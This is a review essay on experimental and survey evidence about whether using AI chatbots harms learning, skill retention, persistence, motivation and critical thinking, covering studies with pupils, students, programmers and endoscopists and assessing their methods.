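The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, published in a journal in 2025. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics they had already covered. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

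The classes differed only in the help pupils had during practice. Some had their textbook and notes, some had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had a tutor version of the same chatbot. The researchers had given the tutor version the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without giving away the answer. The school assigns pupils to ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

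The estimated average scores, out of 100, were:

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

News reports usually describe these results as a 48% rise in practice scores and a 17% fall in exam scores with the plain chatbot. The 17% is a relative figure, equal to about 5 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, on an exam where the average was only 32.

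The tutor version more than doubled practice scores, but pupils who practised with it did no better in the exam than those who practised with a textbook. So a pupil's score while using AI is a poor measure of how much she is learning.

Bastani and colleagues think the plain chatbot probably did harm because pupils copied its answers without working out how to get them, rather than because its mistakes misled them. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only about half the time. But if bad answers had misled the pupils, they should have done worst on exam problems whose matching practice problem the chatbot tended to get wrong, and there was little sign of this. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that makes it even easier for pupils to rely on them instead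 of working problems out.

The pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor version overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

Liu and colleagues found a similar loss with fraction problems and reading comprehension, and *Designing Against Deskilling* cites data from a large online learning platform that suggest the same. But the Turkish exam came right after practice, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted a month.

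### Does the gap last?

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. He let half of them use ChatGPT and told the other half not to use any AI. About 45 days later, he held a surprise test with 20 multiple-choice questions. Students who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right, compared with 68.5% for the others.

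The ChatGPT group had also spent much less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5. The adjusted gap is closer to the effect of studying for an hour with ChatGPT rather than without it. But if people use AI partly to save time, studying less is part of how it affects their learning, and the 11-point gap is the relevant figure.

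This experiment has several weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, although similar numbers dropped out of both groups. Barcaui did not check whether the other group really avoided AI, though any cheating would probably have made the measured gap smaller. Each student prepared one topic but the test covered all of them, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the students' own preparation. Nobody took a test right after the presentations, so it is unclear whether the ChatGPT group forgot faster or had learned less from the start. Barcaui assumed that both groups began at 100% when drawing the graph that shows the ChatGPT group forgetting faster.

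A smaller experiment tested students at both points. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had computer science students in Australia solve three beginners' problems in the programming language C, some with ChatGPT and others with only a web search without generative AI. The analysis covers 55 students.

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
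| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The students with ChatGPT had taken in less to begin with, but both groups forgot very little over the two days, and the amount they forgot did not differ significantly.

But some of the recall questions were about details of the code students had handed in, and the ChatGPT group considered 45% of that code their own, compared with 81% in the other group. People remember less about code they didn't write. A student could forget how her program handled an unusual input and still be able to write another program. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well students remembered their work than of how well they could program.

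### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding more directly, and with people who already knew how to program. Most of their 52 participants had at least four years of experience, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, where they had to find errors, work out what a piece of code did and explain the ideas behind the library.

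The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The researchers attributed this to practice, because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, which was not a significant difference. Some people in the AI group spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

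Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of everyone's screen and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began by themselves, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 |
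| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 86% | 24 |

The first three groups scored far below people without AI, and the last three scored about as well or better. But the 26 programmers were spread over six patterns of use, so each average comes from only a few people. They also chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked why the code worked might have done well on the quiz anyway.

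The quiz had no code-writing questions, on the grounds that small mistakes are easy to correct with AI. So the experiment shows that people learned less about the library, but it didn't measure how much harder they would have found it to write a Trio program alone.

### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

The pupils, students and programmers in these experiments were learning something new. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a skill people already have comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

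Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had begun using an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. Before they had it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards they used it in only some examinations, and in those without it they found adenomas in 22.4%. One would expect this drop if the doctors had come to depend on the marks and become worse at searching for themselves.

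However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI, and the patients before and after were different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctors always found an adenoma in 80% of the patients who had one. If the share of patients with an adenoma was 35.5% before the AI was introduced and 28% afterwards, the detection rate would have fallen from 28.4% to 22.4% without any change in the doctors' skill. A difference that large between two groups of patients at the same clinics would be surprising, and researchers can adjust for things like age, but a smaller difference could account for part of the fall.

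Other things may have changed at the same time. If the centres became busier, doctors may have had less time for each patient. They may also have been less careful in examinations they considered routine. Comparing these centres with similar ones that never introduced AI would help, because a change in workload or in the kind of patients would probably affect both groups.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have grown used to seeing marks on the screen and searched less actively when there were none, much as people who had practised planning routes with a pen did badly when they first had to plan without it. A few weeks without AI might bring the doctors back to their old standard, though the patients they examined in the meantime would still get worse examinations.

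Working with AI can also build skills. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) point out that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found AI helped customer-support agents learn the job. Contractor and Reyes describe the Polish results as "patterns consistent with deskilling", which seems about right. The Polish study is a good reason to run a randomized trial with experienced doctors, but it can't replace one.

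### Studies that found no loss

Several experiments in 2026 found that people did about as well without AI whether or not they had practised with it.

In the largest, *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 adults in Britain practised fraction arithmetic and then took a six-question test without help. Those who had practised with an AI assistant got 62% right and those who had practised alone got 65%, which was not a significant difference. The assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only to people who explicitly asked for it, and fewer than 40% ever did. In the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of people said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers.

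Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, used Othello, a board game in which players try to finish with the most discs of their colour. People played the end of one game with or without an assistant, then the ends of two more games alone. Those with the assistant finished the first game with about 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for those without it. In the later games, people who had had help finished with 0.25 more discs than those who hadn't, with a margin of error from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. A loss of 0.58 discs would be about 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the loss in Turkey, so the experiment can barely rule out a loss of that size.

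Two experiments with logic puzzles gave mixed results. People had to use clues to put six objects in the right order, and could pay a small number of points for the AI to reveal where an object belonged. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people did equally accurate work afterwards whether they had had cheap help, expensive help or no help. But those who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none, perhaps because they were less practised.

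*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the other puzzle experiment, varied how much the AI revealed. The AI showed some of the 132 participants the positions of three objects and others the position of only one. Participants who saw three did about as well afterwards as people who had never had help. Those who saw one did somewhat worse, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard.

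### Studies in which AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised students' test scores, and the AI was ordinary ChatGPT rather than a special tutor. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. Everyone then took a short test without help, and the students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher. A week later, on a new test, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

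Some of the first gain came from cheating. Proctors' notes and the students' own reports suggest that students allowed to use AI while learning were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain.

ChatGPT helped these students and harmed Barcaui's, but the two groups used their time differently. Barcaui's students with AI cut their preparation time nearly in half. At Middlebury the sessions had a fixed length and there was little else to do, so students with AI spent as long on the task as the others. They spent less of that time writing and more reading and looking things up, which is probably better preparation for a test of knowledge. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result is about learning per hour, and that many students use AI to spend fewer hours.

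Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025) reported that people who had practised writing cover letters with an AI tool wrote better ones without it a day later, by 0.41 standard deviations, even though they had put in less effort than people who practised alone. In a further experiment, people who only read an AI-written letter improved about as much, so the tool may have worked mainly by showing people what a good letter looks like.

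Earlier evidence suggested that help from AI can teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, those who could read worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved at mathematics by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. But having no help is a lower standard of comparison than the one in Turkey, where pupils without AI could still use their textbooks and notes.

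### Taking answers and taking hints

The usual explanation for these differences is that people learn less when they take whole answers from AI but lose nothing when they take hints, because hints leave most of the practice to them. The results from the two chatbots in Turkey fit this explanation well. Only the tutor version had the correct solutions, but errors played only a small role, which suggests that this difference was not the main reason for the gap in exam scores.

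*Designing Against Deskilling* reports a second randomized experiment. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. The message might point out that the assistant had done most of the working, but it did not tell them what to do next. These messages roughly halved participants' odds of asking for full answers. Participants who saw them scored higher on the test than people who had used the assistant without them, and close to people who had practised without AI.

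The evidence for this result is a little weak. The researchers had predicted an improvement and used a one-sided test, but the result would not have been significant in a two-sided test. They also tried giving people more points for problems they solved with less help. This reduced overall use of the assistant, but it did not significantly reduce requests for answers or improve test scores.

The rest of the evidence compares people who chose to use AI in different ways. In the fraction experiment, people who asked for the full answer on 10 percentage points more of the problems than others had 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. In the Othello experiment, people who often asked the assistant for a move did worse later, while people who often explained their thinking to it did better. Those who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages finished the later games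 with 1.8 more discs than people who never had an assistant. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, heavy users later placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly, compared with 5.0 for people with similar starting scores who had not used AI.

Weaker or less confident people may ask for more answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people with less confidence in their arithmetic asked for answers more often and did worse on the test. Several of these studies still found the link after adjusting for early scores or confidence. But people who like to think things through will tend both to explain their reasoning to a chatbot and to play better without one, and a few questions about confidence can't fully measure that trait.

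Contractor and Reyes compared kinds of AI use over time. They read students' conversations with ChatGPT with the help of a language model and found that 49% of the AI users mostly asked for explanations, while 32% mostly had ChatGPT do the work. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was ahead of students without AI.

| | Asked for explanations | Had AI do the work |
|---|---|---|
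| Test on the first day | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Essay on the first day, AI allowed | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay a week later, no AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays on the first day, but when they had to write alone, they did no better or worse than students who had never had AI. The other figures for the second week are too imprecise to establish that asking for explanations was better.

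Other results don't fit a simple rule that hints are better for skills than complete answers. In the puzzle experiment that varied how much the AI revealed, less help was associated with worse results. The programmers with the highest quiz scores had taken complete code from the assistant. Lira's participants improved after reading a complete letter.

What people do with the help seems to matter more than how much they get. Seeing where one object belongs in a puzzle is a small amount of help, but it gives away part of the answer and teaches nothing about how to reason from the clues. The programmers who took complete code then asked how it worked, so they did much of the thinking that the quiz tested. A finished letter can serve as a model for the next one, but the answer to a fraction problem doesn't help with a different problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* similarly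 found that people who worked longer by themselves before asking for help improved more, while the number of times they asked made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for time spent working alone.

This suggests that the project manager might even improve her own emails by reading the assistant's closely and working out why their tone is right. She probably would not improve by typing a one-line prompt and sending whatever comes back. But few people have a reason to study an email that is already good enough to send.

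### AI in lessons and homework

Short experiments can't show what happens when pupils have AI for a whole course, with time to form habits and teachers to guide them. Studies of AI in lessons and homework are closer to those conditions, but their results differ.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils typically gain in a year. Teachers led the sessions, and stronger pupils gained most. De Simone and colleagues (2025) also found a gain among pupils in Nigeria who used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot with a teacher's guidance in after-school English classes.

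Strömberg and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and still scored highly on it, which suggests that AI had done it for them. Contractor and Reyes see these students as real-life counterparts of the participants in their own experiment who had AI do the work.

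Supervision may explain part of the difference, since a teacher in the room can stop pupils from just asking the AI for answers. But the settings differed in other ways, and almost any extra help may be an improvement in a classroom with few resources.

Contractor and Reyes combined their own results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations from AI. This does not mean that handing work to a chatbot usually improves a skill, because many of the gains come from systems designed to coach people or from lessons that a teacher guided. The losses often come from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, which most closely match cognitive offloading.

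People can clearly fail to learn a skill when AI does the work for them, though this doesn't always happen. It is much less certain that AI makes experienced people lose skills they already have.

Almost all of these studies tested the skill people had practised with AI, or their knowledge of the same material, so they do not measure effects on other skills. The exam problems in Turkey matched the practice problems, the programmers' quiz was about the library they had just used, and the endoscopists were doing the same examination as before. The researchers did not check whether the Turkish pupils also did worse in physics, or whether the programmers became worse at finding errors in code they had always written themselves.

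## After using AI, do people do worse on work they did not hand over?

If AI makes people less patient with hard work, the harm could extend well beyond the tasks they hand over. The main evidence for this comes from the three experiments by Liu and colleagues, who recruited 1,222 people in the United States and analysed results from 1,058 of them.

In the first two experiments, people practised fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. In the third, they read pairs of short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. Some people practised alone. Others had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and could already see each problem, so they only had to type "answer?" to get the solution. Then the assistant disappeared, and everyone did three more problems without help. They could skip any problem.

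| | Solved after AI | Solved after no AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped after no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fraction experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading experiment (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The two measures overlap, because a skipped problem also counts as unsolved. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the extra skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, with wrong answers accounting for the rest.

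### How solid is the loss of persistence?

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because its exclusion rules removed more weak solvers from the control group than from the AI group. The second experiment used a pretest to avoid this, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in problems skipped shrank to 3 points, or about one extra skipped problem for every eleven people, and was not statistically significant (P = 0.239). Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, those who had used AI still solved fewer test problems (78% compared with 85%) but did not skip significantly more.

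In the second experiment, the control group had a panel of three worked examples, which disappeared before the test just as the assistant did. A sudden change on the screen therefore can't explain the whole gap. But losing three examples is a much smaller loss than losing an assistant that has answered everything, so annoyance may still have contributed to it.

In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped significantly more questions. The researchers counted any answer within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. But the experiment was small, and a single pretest question is a weak check that the two groups started out equal. Carnegie Mellon, where Liu works, reports that the assistant gave people no advantage even while they had it. If the assistant didn't raise their scores, it is less clear why losing it should lower them.

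In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated a practice problem. People who had worked it out themselves might remember the answer, 11/20. They might also remember that 2/3 + 1/4 is 11/12, which they needed again for another test problem. So the gap may come partly from better memory for particular problems and partly from greater skill with fractions.

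Liu and colleagues think the loss of persistence is concentrated among people who used the assistant to get answers. In the second experiment, they asked people how they had used it:

| | Share of AI group | Solved in test | Skipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

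Those who took answers skipped significantly more problems than the control group. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. People who had the assistant but said they didn't use it (third row) solved 89% of the problems, well above the control group's 77%. An assistant they ignored can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably stronger or more determined to begin with. Yet these groups did not differ significantly on the three easy pretest problems, so the pretest could also have missed a difference between the control group and the people who took answers.

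### Why people might give up sooner

Liu and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that AI changes people's sense of how long work should take. Someone who has just had AI solve eleven problems in a few seconds each may feel that two minutes is too long to spend on the twelfth, though it would have seemed normal an hour earlier. The effect could reinforce itself, because each time she uses the assistant, working alone seems more of a burden and the assistant more attractive.

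*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of how people judge their work with AI, offers some indirect support. In the study, AI always reduced people's effort but did not always save time, and tasks could feel shorter because they took less effort. People's expectations could therefore shift even when the assistant is no faster than they are.

The other explanation is that people who use an assistant learn less about what they can do themselves. Someone who solves a hard problem after two false starts learns that she can recover from them. If the assistant solves it for her, she doesn't learn this, and she may take the first difficulty in the next problem as a sign that she can't do it.

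The experiments did not test either explanation, and other evidence is mixed. If unaided work starts to feel harder after using AI, people should report more effort when they return to it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, which used the same fraction task, people rated the mental effort of the unaided test slightly higher after practising with AI (7.8 out of 9) than after practising alone (7.6). But test scores did not drop significantly in that experiment, so there may have been no decline to explain.

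Using AI may leave people overconfident, which would not make them give up. In the Othello experiment by Li and colleagues, people who had received help rated their success in the later unaided games significantly higher than people who had not, although they did not play significantly better.

The explanations also lead to different predictions about whether the effect spreads to other tasks. If someone comes to expect problems in general to take less time, she could become impatient with her tax return as well as with fractions. If she is only unsure whether she can do fractions, that gives her little reason to doubt she can do her taxes.

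### The same task, a few minutes later

Liu and colleagues write that reduced persistence is "a general consequence of AI-assisted problem solving". They found the pattern in two very different subjects, fractions and reading, but each time they tested people on the kind of problem the assistant had just been solving. They did not test whether practising fractions with AI affects how people do on the reading test.

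The experiments show that people can do worse, and may give up sooner, at work they have just been handing over to AI. Finding this effect twice doesn't show that it spreads to other work, just as people who stop practising the piano get worse at the piano but not necessarily at Spanish. It is still unclear whether the same people would also have given up sooner on something else.

### Moving from one office task to another

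Some experiments gave people a different second task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, report four online experiments in which 3,562 people did one piece of professional work, with or without AI, and then another by themselves. The tasks included Facebook posts, emails and a manager's review of an employee's performance, according to Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*.

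AI improved the first piece of work. For example, performance reviews became longer and more analytical. The improvement did not carry over to the second piece, which people wrote alone, but this does not mean that they became worse than those who had worked alone all along.

Their feelings about the work changed more. The researchers write in *Research*, an article for managers republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, that when people moved from AI to solo work, their interest in the work for its own sake (intrinsic motivation) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. People who had worked alone throughout stayed about the same. Those who gave up the AI did feel more in control.

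An 11% drop in motivation does not by itself show that people end up less motivated than they would have been without AI. As an invented example, suppose people rate their motivation at 5.0 out of 7 while using AI and 4.45 on the next task, while those who work alone give 4.45 both times. The first group's motivation drops by 11%, but only because the first task was more fun with AI, and both groups are equally motivated on the second task.

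Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues in which about 270 professionals wrote something by hand, worked on it with AI, or copied and pasted AI output. Everyone then did a second writing task without AI. As in the invented example, people who had copied and pasted enjoyed the first task more than those who had written by hand. But after the second task, their satisfaction with their work was below normal, 21% lower than that of people who had written by hand both times.

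Their confidence in their own ability and their sense that the work was meaningful had dropped by nearly 10% after the first task, and both remained lower after the second. This fits better than the Othello result with the idea that AI deprives people of self-knowledge. People who had collaborated with the AI did not differ meaningfully from those who had written without it.

By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 117 participants in which those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but showed no detectable difference in intrinsic motivation or transfer. With so few people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

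The more the two tasks differed, the stronger the evidence these results provide about spillover. Wu and colleagues describe the second as a "different, unaided task", but in their article for managers they do not specify which task followed which. The tasks they name are all short writing or brainstorming tasks. An email and a performance review both require a suitable tone and a sensible order of points, so a person moving from one to the other would use the same skills or closely related ones. In Yin's experiment, both tasks were writing tasks similar to people's daily work.

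A project manager who spends the morning pasting in emails written by her AI assistant may therefore find her afternoon report duller and be less willing to work on it, even though she never handed that task over. It is less clear whether the report would also be worse, because these studies mainly measured how people felt.

### Creative work without AI

A broad effect seems more likely to show up in creativity, because people use it in so many kinds of work. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on creativity. In both, participants played the video game Snake for a minute between the assisted rounds and the unaided test.

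In the first, 460 people had two minutes per object to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as using trousers as a flag. For three objects, some people saw seven uses that AI had suggested, some saw seven general strategies for finding uses, and some had no help. Then everyone tried a new object without help. A computer model trained on human ratings scored the originality of their ideas.

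In the second, 640 people looked for a word that connects three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". In three practice rounds, the AI gave some people the answer and gave others words associated with each of the three, while the rest had no help. Everyone then did two more rounds alone.

People who got ready-made ideas or answers did not do significantly worse afterwards than people who had no help, but those who got guidance did worse. In the first experiment, people who had seen strategies had ideas for the new object that were less original and more alike. In the second, people who had seen associated words solved a share of the problems that was about 11 percentage points lower than the control group's (95% confidence interval 3 to 19 points).

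This is nearly the reverse of the results from mathematics, where taking answers did more harm than taking hints. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have harmed people because it was longer and more tiring to read. It also appeared automatically after five seconds, whereas people in the fraction experiments could choose to ask for a hint. People may have kept relying on the strategies after they had stopped being useful, as people did with the marks on paper maps in Florean's experiments.

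The test object was new, but the task was the same one people had just practised with AI. A lower score on a fourth round of finding uses for objects doesn't show that someone has become less creative at planning a party or designing a poster. Creativity is a broad ability, but these experiments were about as narrow as the ones with fractions.

### Word problems and graph problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing work people did not hand over to AI. The researchers analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, between 2015 and 2025, by students from about age ten to college. They did not assign anyone to use AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

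They compared two types of problem. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and paste the answer back within seconds. Graph problems were much harder to hand over because students had to read a plot and move points or lines on the screen. If students began using AI for homework, they should have become quicker at word problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but not at graph problems.

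This kind of comparison is called difference-in-differences. The researchers first average the time students took on each topic in each three-month quarter, using logarithms so that changes can be read as percentages. They then fit this equation:

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem × quarters since ChatGPT) + error

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer than others. The quarter effect accounts for changes that affect all problems at once, such as a faster website or a weaker group of students. "Word problem" is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and "quarters since ChatGPT" is 0 until ChatGPT's release and then counts upwards. β is the additional change in word problems, compared with graph problems, in each quarter after the release.

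College students' time on word problems fell by about 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among the youngest pupils. An existing trend can't explain the falls in college and high school, because students there had been taking slightly longer on word problems relative to graph problems before ChatGPT.

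Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether students had simply become more efficient at word problems. They used 12.2 million answers from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student can take. Times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when students took the test unsupervised, but there was no relative change under supervision. Greater efficiency should have shortened these times in both settings, so AI is the more likely reason.

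The time students spent on graph problems stayed about the same at every age. The equation alone couldn't show this, because its quarter effects would absorb a fall in time spent on both types of problem. If using AI had made students less willing to work at mathematics in general, they should have started rushing graph problems too.

The timing records show no sign of a general loss of effort, but steady times do not quite prove that students were trying as hard as before. Students who lost both patience and skill might spend the same time on a problem, because impatience would shorten the attempt and weaker skill would lengthen it. Unlike Liu's participants, these students also had no button for skipping graph problems without consequence.

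### A general decline could stay hidden

Rismanchian and colleagues also tested whether students knew less. The supervised placement test includes an occasional question that the software picks at random, which gave the researchers 6,698 answers to study. They used a similar equation, with the odds of a correct answer in place of time. Over eleven quarters, those odds fell by 25% for word problems relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 60% of the word problems right, they would now get about 53%.

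The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. On the unsupervised test, the odds of a correct answer on word problems rose by 85%, which is consistent with students using AI. But the researchers did not observe whether anyone used it. The study times and test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody knows whether the students who rushed their homework were the ones who did badly on the test.

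The delegated skill here is solving word problems, and graph problems are work that students mostly still did themselves. Spillover would mean that they got worse at graph problems too. But the 25% figure can't show whether they did, because the quarter effects remove any decline that word problems and graph problems have in common. Suppose students used to get 60% of both types right. These two invented outcomes would give the same estimate:

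| | Graph problems now | Word problems now | Odds on word problems relative to graph problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only word problems suffer | 60% | 53% | 0.75 |
| Everything suffers | 50% | 43% | 0.75 |

In the second case, students have become worse at mathematics in general, but the equation doesn't reveal the decline. A study could therefore find a loss only on word problems even if AI were damaging everything students know.

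The scores themselves are more informative. Rismanchian and colleagues' year-by-year plots show that, on the supervised test, the share of word problems students got right declined after 2022, while the share of graph problems stayed roughly flat. This looks like the pattern in the first row of the table. It is also some evidence against spillover to an adjacent skill, because word problems and graph problems often draw on the same algebra.

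This is not strong evidence. There were only about 300 random questions per quarter, split between the two types, so a modest decline could be hard to see. The students who took supervised tests may also have changed from year to year, and a stronger group could hide a loss of skill. The records begin in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting schools, so it is hard to know what scores would have been without AI. Steady scores on graph problems also don't show whether students' reading or their patience outside mathematics changed.

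### Does impatience spread?

Liu and colleagues found that people gave up sooner after using AI for about ten minutes, but years of access to chatbots do not seem to have made ALEKS students rush the problems they had to do themselves. Both findings could be right if the impatience affects only the kind of work people have just handed over, or if it wears off within the hour.

The supervised placement test gives another reason to doubt a lasting effect. Students could no longer copy answers, yet the time they spent on word problems relative to graph problems did not change, with a margin of error of about 3%. If copying had made them impatient with word problems in particular, they should have hurried through them. Here too, less skilled students may have worked more slowly, which could have hidden some impatience.

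The stakes were also very different. A low score on the placement test can delay a student's degree and cost money. Liu's participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to keep working on a hard fraction problem. AI may make people less willing to try when little depends on the result, but leave them able to try when the result matters. Much of ordinary life is closer to the low-stakes situation, including reading a difficult article or checking a claim that sounds wrong.

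There is therefore moderate evidence that people are briefly reluctant to do what the AI was just doing, but the evidence is weaker for skipping than for wrong answers. The evidence that AI makes people less persistent in general is much weaker. The results on boredom and confidence are the best reason to take that possibility seriously, because they come from a second task, though often a similar one.

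### The experiment that would settle more

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people looked for the root cause of a problem with or without AI and then answered follow-up questions alone. Earlier access to AI did no detectable harm and slightly helped participants with less education. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the result is weak evidence about other work.

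No known trial has had people hand one kind of work to AI and then tested them on something clearly different, although one may exist. Liu's materials would make such a trial easy to run. Half the participants would practise fractions with an assistant and half without, and then everyone would do some reading questions and some new fractions alone, in random order. The trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the loss in the second fraction experiment.

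If the assistant's users did worse only on fractions, the harm would be limited to the task they had handed over. If they also skipped more reading questions, their impatience would have spread to other work, since missing practice with fractions would not make people worse at reading. Paying half the people in each group for correct answers would help separate ability from willingness. If payment closed the gap in reading, it would mean people could still do the work but were less willing to do it unpaid.

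## Do people who use AI heavily think less critically?

The studies that people cite most often for a general decline in thinking are mostly surveys, and none were trials of this kind. The surveys found that people who use AI more also describe themselves as thinking less critically. Critical thinking means weighing evidence and questioning claims on almost any subject, so a real loss of it would affect far more than the tasks people hand over. It depends on both skill and disposition, since someone may be able to spot a weak argument but not bother to look for one.

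### A survey of 666 people

For *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media, about how often they used AI tools, how much they relied on digital devices and how critically they thought. Those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking.

Gerlich's study asked people to rate their own critical thinking, though accounts of it differ on this point. He writes that the survey covered "self-reported and assessed" skills and drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a 50-question test. But the questionnaire in his appendix has eight items on critical thinking, and none has a right answer. People rated themselves from 1 to 6 on things like how often they compare several sources and how confident they are that they can recognize fake news. Someone who is bad at recognizing fake news could still choose 6 on that item.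 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks by more than 100 experts, correctly describes the measure as a self-assessment scale.

Self-ratings are an especially awkward way to measure critical thinking. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, argues that people who hand over judgement itself will struggle to notice their judgement getting worse. If so, a survey based on self-ratings could miss a real loss. Self-ratings could also exaggerate a loss, because people who have read that AI makes them lazy may rate themselves lower.

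Another problem is that four of the eight items are about AI. One is about how often people question the motives behind what AI tools tell them. Someone who reads newspapers carefully but trusts her chatbot would get a lower score, so part of the link may only show that people who use AI a lot also trust it. Gerlich's examples of AI tools were virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, so the survey did not measure chatbot use specifically. His offloading items are about things like search engines and phone reminders, and don't mention AI.

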